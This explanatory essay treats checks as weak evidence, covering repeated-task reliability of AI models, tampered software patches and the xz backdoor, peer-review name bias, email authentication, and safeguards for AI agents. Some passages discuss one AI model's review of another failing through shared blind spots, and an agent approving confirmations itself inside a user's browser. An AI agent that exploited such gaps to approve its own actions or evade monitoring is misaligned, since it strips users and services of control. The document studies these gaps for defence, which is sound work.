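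In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do simple things every time. They gave 18 models 544 short tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each task had four similar versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to solve all four versions four times each.

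If each try had an independent 3% chance of error, a model would get all 16 tries right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The models did better than that because their mistakes were concentrated in a few tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra solved 97.8% of tasks on one try and 97.5% four times in a row. Hardly any individual task, then, has a 97.8% chance of success. The model solves most tasks every time and keeps failing a few, so asking it again would rarely expose those failures.

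Success on similar tasks can also mislead. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three versions produced only 11 failures in total, so a good record on those would have given little warning about the fourth. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that at least one model had already failed, which makes failures more common than in ordinary use. They also kept only tasks that most people could solve, although individuals got about 9% of the original versions wrong.

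### When source and inspection are not independent

Nadia's calculation assumes that her test works equally well whoever wrote the patch. But she may have measured its 0.1% error rate on the work of careless strangers. An attacker can run the same tests privately and keep changing a malicious patch until it passes. If half the bad patches she receives pass, the ratio falls from 950 to 1.9, and a stranger's patch that passes has only a 17% chance of being good. Jia Tan hid the xz backdoor in places where reviewers of that project had no reason to look, so an ordinary review would have been weak evidence too.

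Checking one AI model's work with another can also fail simply because the two models share blind spots. Suppose the second model approves nearly all good work and 5% of typical mistakes, so it is about 20 times as likely to approve good work as a typical mistake. If it shares the first model's blind spots and approves half of that model's mistakes, the ratio is only about 2. Kelly and colleagues found some evidence of shared blind spots among models from different companies. In groups of tasks that at least three models failed, the hardest version accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model had failed on a random version.

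### Reviewers who see the author's name

Knowing who wrote something can also change how human reviewers judge it. The chairs of WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining, randomly divided their reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see the authors' names and employers. Two reviewers from each group assessed every paper. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, estimated that seeing this information multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. For a top company's paper, this would raise a 50% chance of a positive review to 68%.

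The reviewers had first said which papers they wanted to review, and those who saw the authors' names preferred papers from top institutions. Some of the difference may therefore reflect who reviewed which paper.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Nobel and novice*. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. In their main comparison, everyone received the same invitation, which named no author. Those who accepted then got the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name. About 100 people reviewed each version.

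| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |

The odds that a reviewer would not recommend rejection were more than six times higher with Smith's name on the paper than with Inoua's, although the text was identical. That effect is larger than the effect of a pass on Nadia's weak test.

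Some of this may be reasonable, since a laureate's papers are probably better than average and a reviewer may not be able to check every step. But reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave the paper higher marks for specific qualities, such as whether the data supported its conclusions. If an editor treats such a review as independent evidence and also credits Smith for his record, the name counts twice. Suppose the record gives odds of 3 to 1 and the content alone has a ratio of 1/2. The correct result is 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A reviewer who has already included the record will report 1.5, and an editor who multiplies that by 3 again gets 82%.

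Other experiments have found smaller or different effects. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study by Rebecca Blank that randomly assigned 1,498 economics papers to reviewers who either knew or did not know who had written them. It found no significant difference for authors at the highest- or lowest-ranked institutions, but authors at mid-ranked institutions did better when reviewers knew who they were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports weak evidence of such bias in the review of conference abstracts.

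An author's name can influence a reviewer more when the quality of the work is hard to judge, as it is in peer review. When a large machine learning conference sent some submissions to two separate committees, the results implied that only 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again if the review were repeated.

The simplest safeguard is to judge the content before looking at the name. A code-hosting site could hide a contributor's name until the maintainer has rated the patch, then reveal it before the maintainer decides whether to merge. Anonymity is imperfect, though, and Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40% to 50% of the time. A maintainer who suspects an attack also needs the contributor's history to decide what to look for.

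### How email combines the two

Email began without any check on the sender, so anyone could put any address in the "From" line. Three standards now let the receiving server test whether a message really comes from the domain it names:

1. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks the list for the domain in the return address, which most recipients never see.
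2. DKIM adds a digital signature that covers the body of the message and some of its headers. The receiving server finds the public key in the domain's DNS records.
3. DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" line. The owner can ask receiving servers to deliver messages that fail, put them in the spam folder or refuse them.

Without DMARC, a spammer could pass SPF for a domain of their own while showing the recipient a bank's address.

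But spammers can also register a domain and set up all three standards correctly. Email security firms were reporting spam that passed SPF as early as 2004, soon after its introduction. Spammers also break into real accounts, whose messages then pass every check. Or they send themselves one message through a respected provider, which signs it, and then forward the signed copy to thousands of people. The signature stays valid because DKIM doesn't cover where the message is delivered.

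Passing these checks is therefore weak evidence that a message is wanted. If 95% of legitimate mail and 80% of spam passed, legitimate mail would be only about 1.2 times as likely to pass as spam. The main benefit of the checks is that a filter can keep a record for each domain without outsiders distorting it.

Suppose 5% of the mail from an online shop's domain is spam, so the odds of spam are 1 to 19. A new message links to a website registered yesterday. If 20% of spam messages and 0.2% of legitimate ones contain such a link, the link multiplies the odds by 100, to 100 to 19. The message now has an 84% chance of being spam, and the shop may have lost control of its account.

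The opposite can happen with an unfamiliar domain. Suppose 80% of mail from new domains is spam, but this message quotes an email the recipient sent to the same person last week. If 10% of legitimate messages and 0.1% of spam contain such a quote, the chance of spam falls to 4%.

Many filters estimate such ratios for individual words and multiply them together. This assumes the words occur independently, which is often false. If "claim", "cash" and "prize" each have a ratio of 5 but always appear together, their combined ratio is 5, not 125. SpamAssassin, a free filter, instead adds up points for suspicious features of the sender and the content. By default, it marks a message as spam at five points. Adding points is much like multiplying ratios, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors.

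Large providers also use their customers' spam reports. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends its users at least 5,000 messages a day to use all three standards and to keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. The reports come from people who have looked at the message, and authentication determines which sender each report counts against.

### Limiting the damage from a bad output

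Some bad outputs will get past any combination of checks, so it also helps to limit what they can do. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, August 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends that when an AI agent presents credentials, the service check who runs it and what its user has allowed. Before any important action, the briefing says, the service should also apply its own safeguards, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

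The second set works even if an agent has no credentials. An agent that uses a customer's own browser may send a website the same cookies and device information as the customer would. Loosemore therefore advises services to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person pressed the button. His diagram includes the rule "No signature, no entry", but a service can enforce it only against agents that identify themselves. Enforcing it too strictly could encourage operators to disguise their agents as ordinary customers.

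A spending cap can limit expected losses more than choosing a trusted agent does. If an agent with a good record has a 1% chance of making a bad purchase and can spend $5,000, its expected loss is up to $50. An unknown agent with a 10% chance and a $200 cap has an expected loss of at most $20. The cap should apply to the customer's account rather than to each agent, so that adding agents doesn't raise the total limit.

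Requests for confirmation have to reach the user through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent in the user's browser could click "yes" on a web page, but it would have a harder time approving a request on the user's locked phone. Loosemore would reserve such requests for unusual or irreversible actions, which also makes users less likely to approve them without thinking.

When people can undo an action, they have time to inspect it afterwards. If an airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours and customers notice 90% of bad bookings in that time, the expected loss falls by 90%. Software projects can get a similar benefit by releasing a change to a few test machines first. Early testing of this kind helped limit the damage from the xz backdoor.

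Unlike making a hotel booking, leaking a medical file can't be undone, however quickly someone notices the mistake. For irreversible actions like this, the service has to refuse or ask before the agent acts.
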